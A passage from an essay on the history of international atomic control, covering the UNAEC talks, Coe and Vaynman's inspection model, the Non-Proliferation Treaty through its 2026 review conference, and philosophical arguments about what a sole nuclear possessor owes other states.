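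On 14 February, according to the United Nations record, Gromyko told the Council that the American proposals were one-sided and came from a wish for a monopoly. Four days later he submitted twelve amendments to the UNAEC's report, and for about two weeks agreement looked possible. One amendment called for "inspection, supervision and management" by an international body at all existing plants making bomb material, as soon as a treaty came into force. Then on 5 March, presumably on instructions from Moscow, he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and described it as a scheme for American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy.

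The February amendment had been less generous than it looked. The Soviet Union would have accepted international managers at the existing plants, but those were the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and it had no comparable plants of its own at the time.

Other delegates then asked whether inspectors could search for hidden plants. Gromyko answered that the treaty would define the scope of inspection. When they asked in writing whether the inspectors would come from many countries, he said the question was out of order. According to *Soviet Refuses Full Inspection of Its Atomic Resources*, a news dispatch, in May he ruled out unlimited inspection and said Russia could not give up its veto over the control authority's decisions. In December he had seemed willing to give up part of that veto.

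On 11 June 1947, almost a year after the Gromyko Plan, the Soviet Union at last described the inspection it had in mind. An International Control Commission, with the same member states as the UNAEC, would work within the framework of the Security Council:

- Its inspectors would periodically visit mines, plants making atomic materials and atomic power stations.
- They could enter any enterprise in the atomic industry, examine its records, and weigh and analyse its stocks.
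- They could carry out special inspections if they suspected a breach of the ban.
- The Commission would make recommendations to governments and, on punishing violators, to the Security Council.

The Commission would also have its own laboratories, and states could do any peaceful research. Governments would keep their mines and plants. The proposal was much fuller than any earlier Soviet offer, but it still relied on national ownership with inspectors, the system Lilienthal's consultants had rejected in 1946. The ban on weapons would still be a separate treaty and would come first.

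The British sent Gromyko a list of questions in August. His answers exposed the plan's main weakness: inspectors would normally visit only the plants that governments had declared. They could investigate further if a government's reports looked suspicious, if the fuel did not match the accounts, or if they noticed something themselves. Shils pointed out that inspectors who saw only declared plants would have little chance to become suspicious. They could not rely on the accounts either, because nobody can measure exactly how much material goes through a separation plant. If a plant makes 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and measurements leave 3 percent unaccounted for, the missing 30 kilograms might be stuck in the pipes or might have been diverted to make a bomb.

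On 11 August, the day the British sent their questions, the majority adopted a Canadian resolution that the Soviet proposals were not an adequate basis for control, without waiting for the answers. Gromyko had just begun to talk about points of agreement and had shown interest in quotas, which the majority's papers proposed as a way to divide atomic activities between countries. Shils thought the majority should have explored this, even though it would probably have come to nothing. The later Soviet *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) suggests he was right about the likely outcome, since it told the delegation to discuss quotas without treating the discussion as consent to them.

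The majority's second report, in September 1947, restricted aerial surveys and searches for hidden plants to meet Soviet objections. Gromyko called it "absolutely unsound".

### The end of the talks

The UNAEC went over the Soviet proposals again in the winter and spring of 1948. By the end, everyone agreed that no state should make or own atomic bombs, and that there should be some kind of international control with an international staff. They disagreed about what the controls would be and when they would start. The Soviet Union wanted an immediate treaty to destroy all atomic bombs within ninety days, and refused to make this depend on a treaty about control. In May 1948 the UNAEC reported a stalemate. That year, according to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate complained that the UNAEC had had quite enough time to conclude a ban.

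In September 1948 the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons and cutting the forces of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council by a third within a year. The cuts would have left the Soviet army's proportional advantage over the others unchanged, while the ban would have taken away the weapon the United States relied on to offset it.

The General Assembly did not want the talks to end, so in November it asked the five permanent members and Canada to consult each other. The United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) includes Soviet amendments to one point in a British list of topics. The six governments approved this report on 24 October 1949, eight weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The negotiators suspended the talks the following month.

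### The Soviet bomb programme

In August 1945, ten months before Gromyko presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The USSR Council of Ministers ordered the programme's design bureau to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium-235 bomb by 1 June.

The bureau missed the first date by almost twenty months. If it had met the date, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb less than seven months after submitting its inspection proposals.

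Writing in 1948, Shils did not know about the programme. He blamed the Soviet delegates' delays mostly on their leaders' ignorance, supposing that the leaders did not understand what the bomb could do and that their spies' reports probably never reached them. The August 1945 order shows that this was wrong. He also suggested that the Soviet Union might be stalling until it had its own bomb, and this guess has held up much better.

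### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

Holloway's account is the strongest evidence that Stalin would have refused any American proposal. Stalin wanted his own bomb and wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. It therefore made sense for him to criticise the Baruch Plan and put forward a coherent alternative, whether or not he expected anyone to accept it. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

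In his next sentence, however, Gromyko wrote that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If that was Stalin's reason, he might have acted differently towards an American government he trusted. Gromyko was also recalling Stalin's intentions four decades later. And the Soviet bomb programme does not prove that Stalin had ruled out an agreement, because a government can negotiate and build at the same time, as the United States was doing.

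The Soviet record in the UNAEC is better evidence. In October 1946 Gromyko rejected an international uranium inventory, although it would not have taken any plant or weapon from the Soviet Union. Until the talks broke down in 1948, Moscow also refused to make the destruction of American bombs depend on any control. A government that wanted a deal and merely disliked Baruch's terms would probably have given way on one of these points.

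### Whether the American terms caused the failure

Shils and Wu both put part of the blame on the United States. Wu faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet side needed. Shils calls it a serious omission that neither the Americans nor their allies worked out a shorter timetable in the UNAEC, one that would have brought other countries under control while the United States was giving up its bombs. The Soviet Union would then have spent less time unable to build bombs while the Americans still had theirs. In July 1946, Henry Wallace had made the same complaint about the order of stages.

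Any Soviet government would have found that order hard to accept. But the terms on inspection became easier in 1947, and the Soviet response did not change. Moscow also rejected international management of the plants in language that suggested it would probably refuse a better version too. The American terms explain the Soviet refusal in 1946 better than the continued refusal in 1948.

### Whether either government still wanted an agreement

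Washington lost hope of an agreement in mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely most on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*. By August, Baruch's delegation was preparing for a Soviet refusal. If Holloway is right about Stalin, each government was then negotiating mainly to put the blame for failure on the other. Shils thought the Americans came to this only gradually, as they grew more exasperated.

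Some evidence from that autumn points the other way. On 18 November 1946 the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, told the deputy foreign minister, Dekanozov, that he had discussed atomic control with Truman twice, and asked to see Stalin. Dekanozov (1946), in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin*, reported Smith as saying that Truman attached great importance to the question. If Truman had wanted only a public quarrel, he probably wouldn't have had his ambassador raise the subject privately, though Smith may have been exaggerating.

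It is also unclear whether this is a separate explanation. If both governments had lost interest by mid-1946, the terms on offer or the problem of inspection had probably put them off.

### Inspection and the security of the inspected state

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a general account of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), with the Cold War as one of their cases. Arms control needs monitoring, because a government won't disarm unless it can see that its rival is disarming too. But monitoring also reveals information that would help the inspecting state attack. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

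A simplified example with invented numbers shows how their formal model works. Suppose the treaty opens 40 percent of Soviet industrial sites to inspectors, and the chance of catching a secret bomb programme equals the share of sites open. Inspectors then have a 40 percent chance of finding it.

- **The United States** gains 20 points from ending the arms race, and loses 100 if the Soviet Union builds a bomb that nobody detects. It thinks there is a one in two chance that the Soviet Union will try. With 40 percent of sites open, its expected loss is half of 60 percent of 100, which is 30 points, so the treaty leaves it 10 points worse off.
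- **The Soviet Union** gains 30 points from getting rid of the American bombs. Opening every site would cost it 60 points, because an enemy would learn where everything was, and opening a smaller share costs proportionally less. With 40 percent open, it loses 24 points and comes out 6 ahead.

| Soviet sites open to inspectors | Net result for the United States | Net result for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
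| 20 percent | −20 | +18 |
| 40 percent | −10 | +6 |
| 50 percent | −5 | 0 |
| 60 percent | 0 | −6 |
| 80 percent | +10 | −18 |

The United States needs at least 60 percent of sites open, and the Soviet Union can accept no more than 50 percent. Both countries would be better off in a world without atomic bombs, but there is no treaty that both would sign.

Either of two changes would make a treaty possible. If the United States thought the chance of cheating was only one in four, it would be satisfied with 20 percent inspection, and any level from 20 to 50 percent would suit both sides. Alternatively, inspectors might learn less that was useful to an attacker. If the Soviet Union lost 30 points instead of 60 by opening every site, it could accept any level of inspection, and the two sides could agree on 60 percent or more. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was partly an attempt at this second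 change, because the Authority's staff would have worked mostly in the Authority's own plants and, except for the uranium survey, would not have had to search through everyone else's.

The history of the talks fits this account well. Shils wrote that the Soviet leaders saw the barrier against foreign observers as one of their most important defences. The American monopoly made that barrier more valuable, because a map of Soviet industry was most dangerous in the hands of the only country with atomic bombs. By mid-1947 both sides accepted inspection. The Soviet Union had offered access to declared plants, and the majority had cut back its plans for searching elsewhere. But they were still far apart on undeclared sites, where any secret programme would have been.

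The model leaves out a Soviet concern that Shils thought important. He argued that the Soviet leaders feared their own people as well as foreign armies, and did not want Soviet citizens to meet foreigners who could describe life elsewhere. A treaty could limit what inspectors learned about factories, but it could hardly stop them from talking to citizens. The model also does not explain why Moscow opposed international management so fiercely, or why the two sides fought so long over the veto.

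Even so, this explanation accounts for more of the record than the other three, because it explains why concessions on both sides did not produce an agreement. It is also compatible with Holloway's view of Stalin. A ruler who could not risk letting inspectors search his country had strong reasons to build a bomb and to offer only the inspection he could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, any one of which might have been enough. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have led to a different outcome.

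### What different American choices might have changed

Earlier disclosure, as Bohr proposed in 1944 or Stimson in September 1945, might have made the Soviet leaders a little less afraid of how the Americans would use what inspectors learned. But the treaty in the example also fails because the Americans expect cheating, and American openness would not have changed that expectation unless the Soviet Union had opened up too. By the time Stimson wrote his memorandum, Stalin had already ordered the crash programme.

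**Different stages.** This change had the best chance of producing an agreement. If the United States had stopped making bombs when the treaty took effect, or given them up sooner, the treaty would have been worth more to Moscow. In the example, raising the Soviet gain from 30 points to 36 is enough for the two sides to agree at 60 percent. Nobody knows what the real figures were. The Soviet Union's refusal to link the destruction of the bombs to controls suggests that it wanted more than a faster timetable, but the Americans never offered one.

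**A kept veto.** In August 1947 a committee of the UNAEC listed five matters on which the Soviet Union and the majority disagreed:

- the veto on sanctions
- the safeguards
- the number of treaties
- the order and timing of the stages
- whether the international agency should do research on atomic weapons

If the United States had given way on the veto, it would have lost very little and removed one disagreement, but the dispute over safeguards would have remained. Shils wanted the United States to make the concession anyway, to be sure it had explored every chance of agreement. If it had also offered a faster timetable and Moscow had still refused to let inspectors look for hidden plants, the other governments in the UNAEC would have known by 1947 that inspection was the remaining obstacle.

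## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: an offer that was accepted

Twenty years after the UNAEC reported its stalemate, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which most of the world later accepted. States without the bomb promised never to acquire one and agreed to let inspectors check, while the states that had it promised to negotiate about disarmament. This was a much less generous offer than Baruch's, under which the United States would eventually have given up all its bombs.

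### From Eisenhower's speech to the treaty

When President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the American monopoly had been over for four years and Britain also had a bomb. Eisenhower dropped the idea that control had to come first. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that the nuclear powers give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to share with other countries for peaceful uses such as farming. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) saw an advantage in being able to start the plan before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection.

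The plan also required little sacrifice from the United States. Two days later Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give the agency two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. If a side with 1,000 kilograms gives up 60 and a side with 100 gives up 20, the larger side's advantage grows from ten to one to almost twelve to one.

Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. He had a point, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Moscow eventually accepted the agency anyway, and it began work in Vienna in 1957. The nuclear powers never gave it much nuclear material because they preferred to deal with their customers directly. Inspection became its most important job.

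France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President John Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and Moscow was particularly worried about West Germany. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the treaty was signed on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

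### What each side promised

The IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985) groups the articles by who undertakes what. These are the ones that matter most for the bargain:

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states to make them |
| II | Non-nuclear states will not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Non-nuclear states accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work, and nobody exports fissionable material to them without it |
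| IV | Every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful atomic energy, and those who can will help others develop it |
| VI | Every party will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| VIII | The parties can review the treaty every five years, and any amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 |
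| X | A party can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

Inspection under Article III works like an audit. A government declares its fissionable material and keeps accounts of it. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. They aim to notice in time if about one bomb's worth goes missing, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

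The two main promises differ greatly in strength. Article II applies from the day a state joins, and inspectors check compliance. Article VI commits states only to negotiate, with no deadline for a result and nobody to check compliance. The original American and Soviet drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and non-nuclear states such as Mexico pressed for an article on it.

### Why governments could accept it

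In 1946 the United States alone had the bomb and was asking its main rival to forgo it. By 1968 both had it, and both stood to gain if no more countries acquired it. The largest sacrifice fell on countries without bombs, most of which had no serious plan to build any. Some of those that could have built one quickly, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection.

The nuclear-armed states also did not have to agree on stages, the main dispute of 1946, because Article VI required them only to negotiate. Each could sign the treaty and keep its arsenal.

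Inspectors went mostly to states without weapons. That removed the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe, because the Soviet Union no longer had to open its factories to its main rival. West Germany and Japan complained, fearing for their commercial secrets and their ability to compete with American firms. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors. The United States gave up little, because he excluded anything of direct significance for national security.

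States also kept their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, so none had to accept the foreign managers that Moscow had refused in 1947. The treaty's system is close to the Soviet proposal of June that year, which relied mostly on visits to declared plants. The majority in the UNAEC had thought that proposal inadequate. Such a system became acceptable once the inspected states were no longer the ones the United States most feared.

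The majority's old objection still proved right. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret bomb programme, some of it at a site where they had regularly visited other buildings. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but governments can decline to sign it.

Lilienthal's consultants had also warned that national plants would leave neighbours guessing at each other's intentions. A state can lawfully enrich uranium under Article IV, learn most of what it needs to build a bomb, and then withdraw under Article X. The clearest case of breakout under the treaty is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

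### Whether it limited the spread of weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, notes that no state has left the treaty since North Korea.

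The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. American alliances removed the main reason for several rich countries to build a bomb, and most of the parties would never have tried. India, Pakistan and Israel, the states that most wanted one, never signed. But the treaty did give governments without the bomb a way to reassure each other, and South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs. An offer that the most determined states refuse can still be worth making, although it does not solve the problem Baruch and Gromyko were arguing about, which was how to restrain a determined rival.

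### How the holders kept their side

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, regularly updated) estimates that the number of warheads worldwide fell 83 percent, from about 70,300 at its peak in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. But the peak came 16 years after the treaty entered into force, and most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. The timing suggests that better relations between Washington and Moscow did more than Article VI to reduce stockpiles.

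| State | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 620 | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 290 | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 190 | 190 | Never joined |
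| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 |

The five states that made the promise in Article VI hold about 96 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart weapons they had already retired. The number available to the military rose by roughly 130 in a year (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and that in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads.

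The treaty initially ran for only 25 years, so the non-nuclear states could press the holders by threatening to let it lapse. They gave this up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Review conferences agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010 (Gaillot, 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). Both were political commitments, which the holders could ignore without risking the treaty's expiry.

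### What Article VI requires

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The judges split seven to seven on that question in their opinion of July 1996. The president's casting vote settled the answer, which left open whether a state could lawfully use or threaten to use them in the extreme case of fighting for its survival. The judges were unanimous on Article VI, holding that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

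That phrase went beyond the treaty's own wording, in which the parties promised only to pursue negotiations. On the court's reading, a government that negotiates for fifty years without result has not met its obligation. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its bombs, later sued nuclear-armed states over disarmament, but the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether those states had met their obligation.

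The nuclear-weapon states read the article more narrowly. They point out that it binds "each of the Parties", sets no deadline, and pairs nuclear disarmament with a treaty on general disarmament, which has no prospect of being agreed. They also point to the warheads they have dismantled. Several argue that disarmament has to wait for better security conditions, and that removing the weapons first could make a large war between these states more likely.

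Their textual argument has some merit, because the drafters could have set a deadline and did not. The argument from security conditions is harder to accept as a reading of the article. The holders largely create those conditions themselves, so if their promise applies only once conditions improve, each holder is left to judge when it must act.

### India's charge and the ban treaty

In the 1960s India asked for a treaty that balanced the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. It refused to sign the final treaty, which it considered discriminatory. Under the cut-off date in Article IX, for example, China, which tested in 1964, is a nuclear-weapon state for as long as the treaty lasts, while India, which tested in 1974, could join only by disarming. After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

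Defenders of the treaty answer that it did not create the inequality. Five states already had the bomb, and the realistic alternative was probably a world with more nuclear states. This answer is good for 1968 but weaker for the period since 1995, when the non-nuclear states' promise not to acquire the bomb became permanent, while the nuclear states were still promising only to negotiate disarmament.

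India was also defending its own freedom to build a bomb, but its later treatment supports part of its complaint. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology, at American urging, exempted India from their rule against supplying states that do not accept full inspection. Non-nuclear states that had kept their promise could see that India had gained much of what Article IV offers while keeping its weapons.

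In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. It entered into force in 2021. A nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed if it takes its weapons out of service at once and destroys them on an agreed schedule. The parties would later choose a body to verify this. Much like the Gromyko Plan, the treaty puts the ban first and leaves much of the checking to be arranged afterward. No nuclear-armed state has joined. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join, because the ban was incompatible with the deterrence that they believed had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

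### The treaty in 2026

The last agreed limits on American and Russian arsenals ended on 5 February 2026, when New START expired. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 and never resumed. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that without limits the two countries could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

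Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports the American reply from Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control. He argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", given China's build-up and the shorter-range Russian weapons that New START had not covered. Both gaps were real, but keeping the old limits for a year would not have prevented the United States from seeking a wider treaty.

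The parties held their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. Many other states wanted the document to mention that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

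Those attacks could make other governments less willing to accept inspection. Whether or not the attackers used anything inspectors had found, the attacks showed that accepting inspection does not protect a plant from bombing. Iran is an unusual case, though, because it had breached its agreement.

The draft had already lost most of its content on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states forced out language calling on them to begin negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. A direct call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START was also dropped, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Removing this language is hard to defend even on the nuclear-weapon states' own reading of Article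 VI, because negotiating is the one thing they agree it requires.

Each of the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals says it is willing to talk on some terms. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations with Washington should have begun "yesterday", DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China insists that the United States and Russia substantially cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts any limit on its own, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Gromyko also wanted the better-armed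 side to go first, and the United States still has not agreed to that order.

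## Arguments about what a sole possessor owes other states

Since 1946, American governments have refused to give up their bombs until other states accept controls, and they have usually justified this as a duty to protect Americans. Philosophers, lawyers and one American president have offered six arguments that bear on whether the United States also morally owed something to everyone else. Most of them were addressing other subjects, so the 1940s are a fair test of whether their arguments hold for atomic bombs.

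### Risk without consent

A state that builds an atomic bomb puts foreigners in danger. It may use the bomb, lose control of it, or frighten a rival into building one, and the foreigners never agreed to the danger. If it is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent, the state owes them either a say in the matter or a real effort to reduce the danger.

Applied strictly, this rule would forbid almost everything, since every driver endangers strangers without asking them. In a 1972 article on accident law, the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested limiting complaints to dangers that are mostly one-sided. Drivers expose one another to roughly the same danger, so none of them has a complaint against ordinary driving. But a family whose house is hit by a falling aeroplane does have a complaint, because the family posed no similar danger to the pilot.

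During the monopoly, a single American aircraft could destroy a foreign city, and no other country could do the same to an American one. The Soviet government's complaint was weaker than this suggests, because its army threatened Western Europe and the shrunken American army could not match it. People who threatened nobody had the strongest complaint. In March 1946 the US Navy moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini off their atoll so that it could test bombs there. They had no practical way to refuse, and radiation has kept their descendants from resettling the atoll.

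This argument gives the possessor a reason to warn others and reduce the danger, but no reason to share the weapon, since a second owner would add to the danger.

### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defined freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time with nothing to stop him, and so the slave has to watch his moods and try to please him. In a 2010 article, Pettit applied this idea to states, arguing that a weak state that must avoid displeasing a strong one is unfree even if the strong one never interferes.

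On this account, the American monopoly wronged other states simply by existing without any outside check. Even people in a friendly country could feel this. *The Dominating Atom* (1946), an item in the British weekly *The Spectator*, described the bomb as throwing a "threatening shadow" over politics as long as there was no agreement to control it.

One objection is that nobody can help being stronger than somebody else. A heavyweight boxer could hurt almost anyone he passes in the street, but he does not wrong them by walking past. Pettit answers that the boxer lives under laws that would punish him, and that power is objectionable when it is not under any such control. The United States could not forget how to make a bomb, but on this view it needed only to accept limits that other states could enforce.

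It is harder to decide whose freedom was at stake. Pettit thought that a state has a full claim not to be dominated only if it represents its own people. Stalin dominated Soviet citizens far more thoroughly than the United States dominated anyone, so a check on American power that left Stalin freer might not have reduced domination overall. Baruch's terms had a related fault. They removed the veto over punishment, so the United States would have answered to a majority made up mostly of its friends, which would hardly have checked its power.

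The monopoly also gave Washington less control than its critics feared. Wu concludes that the bomb was too destructive to be useful for influencing the shifts of power in those years. In 1948, while only the United States had atomic bombs, communists took over Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces blockaded Berlin.

### Truman's trust

On 9 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Nagasaki, President Truman said in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force." He promised to keep the secret of the bomb until the world had a way to control it. On 27 October, Time reported, he called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" and assured the world's thoughtful people that the United States would not violate it. He hoped nations would one day permanently outlaw atomic weapons.

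In law, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. He may not use it for his own profit, he must keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries, and they can ask a court to remove him. Truman called the United States a trustee without accepting these duties. His phrase "constitute ourselves" was accurate, since nobody else appointed the United States and no court could have removed it.

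The language of trust also had a bad history. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations described the welfare of peoples in the defeated empires' colonies as "a sacred trust of civilisation", and then handed the colonies to the victorious powers to govern. Those powers at least had to send the League a yearly report, whereas Truman's government published no accounts of its trust, and most members of Congress did not know how many bombs it held. Secretary of State Byrnes also hoped that the bomb would make Molotov easier to deal with in London, which meant using the trust property for American advantage.

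The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti has given the idea a form that avoids some of these objections. In a 2011 essay he argued that every government is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens, so it must take foreigners' interests into account when its policies affect them, even if no treaty requires it to. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the full version, compares sovereignty today to owning a flat in a crowded building, and the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts.

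Benvenisti knew that governments had used "humanity" as cover for colonial rule. In a 2013 post for the *AJIL Symposium* on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he answered that his version gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions but gives no state a licence to intervene in another. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, when discussing what the living owe to later generations. In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti reads the opinion as support for his theory. But the opinion concerns greenhouse gases, and no court has applied the idea to a weapon.

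In 1946 the United States partly met this standard. Eleven other governments could object in the UNAEC, but Baruch's delegation changed little when the French, Dutch, Canadians and Australians objected.

The Marshall Islands, which include Bikini, are a stricter test, because there the United States became a legal trustee. In 1947 the United Nations placed the islands under American trusteeship as a "strategic area", supervised by the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb there called Bravo. According to *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984), an unexpected wind spread the fallout over more than 1,500 square miles. The islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States continued them until 1958. Because it could veto its own supervision, its legal trusteeship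 was not much better than a self-appointed one.

### Duties to one's own citizens

Most people think that a government should put its own citizens first. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asked why. He pointed out that states treat their citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. A government may tax its citizens, conscript them and take their land for a road, but it may not do these things to people in the next country. So the tie between a state and its citizens cannot simply strengthen every duty the state owes them.

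Goodin argued that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that dividing up the work is the best way to carry them out. A hospital assigns each patient a particular doctor, though all patients matter equally, and states divide up responsibility for people in the same way. On this view, a government may protect its own people first but may not harm foreigners to do so. If some people have no effective protector, as refugees often do not, the duty to help them falls back on everyone who can.

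By that reasoning, the United States owed other states a good deal in 1946, because no government could protect its people from an atomic war and the American government was far better placed than any other to prevent one.

In *On Nationality* (1995), the political philosopher David Miller objected to Goodin's account. He argued that if states were only a way of dividing up general duties, the division would make little sense, because it leaves the poorest people to the governments least able to help them. Miller thinks that belonging to the same nation creates obligations of its own. If he is right, a government may refuse some sacrifices that Goodin would require, although Miller agrees that it must still respect foreigners' basic rights.

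This disagreement mattered less in 1946 than it might have, because the American monopoly was going to end. An American born that year would live almost entirely under the threat of Soviet bombs, and a government that puts its citizens first has to consider those years too. The sooner an official expected the monopoly to end, the less reason he had to see a conflict between protecting Americans and offering to share control.

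The duty to citizens set one firm limit, which was that a president could not give away his country's defences against the wishes of its legislature. Truman needed the Senate to approve any treaty.

### Hobbes and the danger of going first

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a common power to keep order, people live in a state of war. He thought that kings lived in this condition with one another, always armed and watching. His first rule for it was that everyone should "endeavour peace, as far as he has hope of obtaining it", and may otherwise use every means of war. His second was that people should give up their freedom to do whatever they like only if others do the same. He warned that anyone who keeps his promises when nobody else does makes himself a prey.

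Under Hobbes's rules, a sole possessor should keep offering peace while there is any hope of it, but should not disarm alone. Each side can use these rules as an excuse to wait, as both the Americans and the Soviets could have done. The Americans would not give up their bombs before controls were in place, and the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before it would discuss controls.

The solution is to divide the bargain into steps small enough that no state makes itself prey by going first. If the United States had stopped making bombs in 1946, it would still have had nine, along with every plant it needed to make more. Hobbes gives no reason against a step like that. South Africa went much further and dismantled all six of its bombs before any rival made a matching concession. It did not make itself prey either, because it had no nuclear-armed enemy nearby and the wars on its borders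 were ending.

Hobbes thought people needed peace because they were roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest. He also wrote that anyone whose power was irresistible would rule by right of that power. A state that believed its monopoly was decisive might conclude that it had no need to bargain.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

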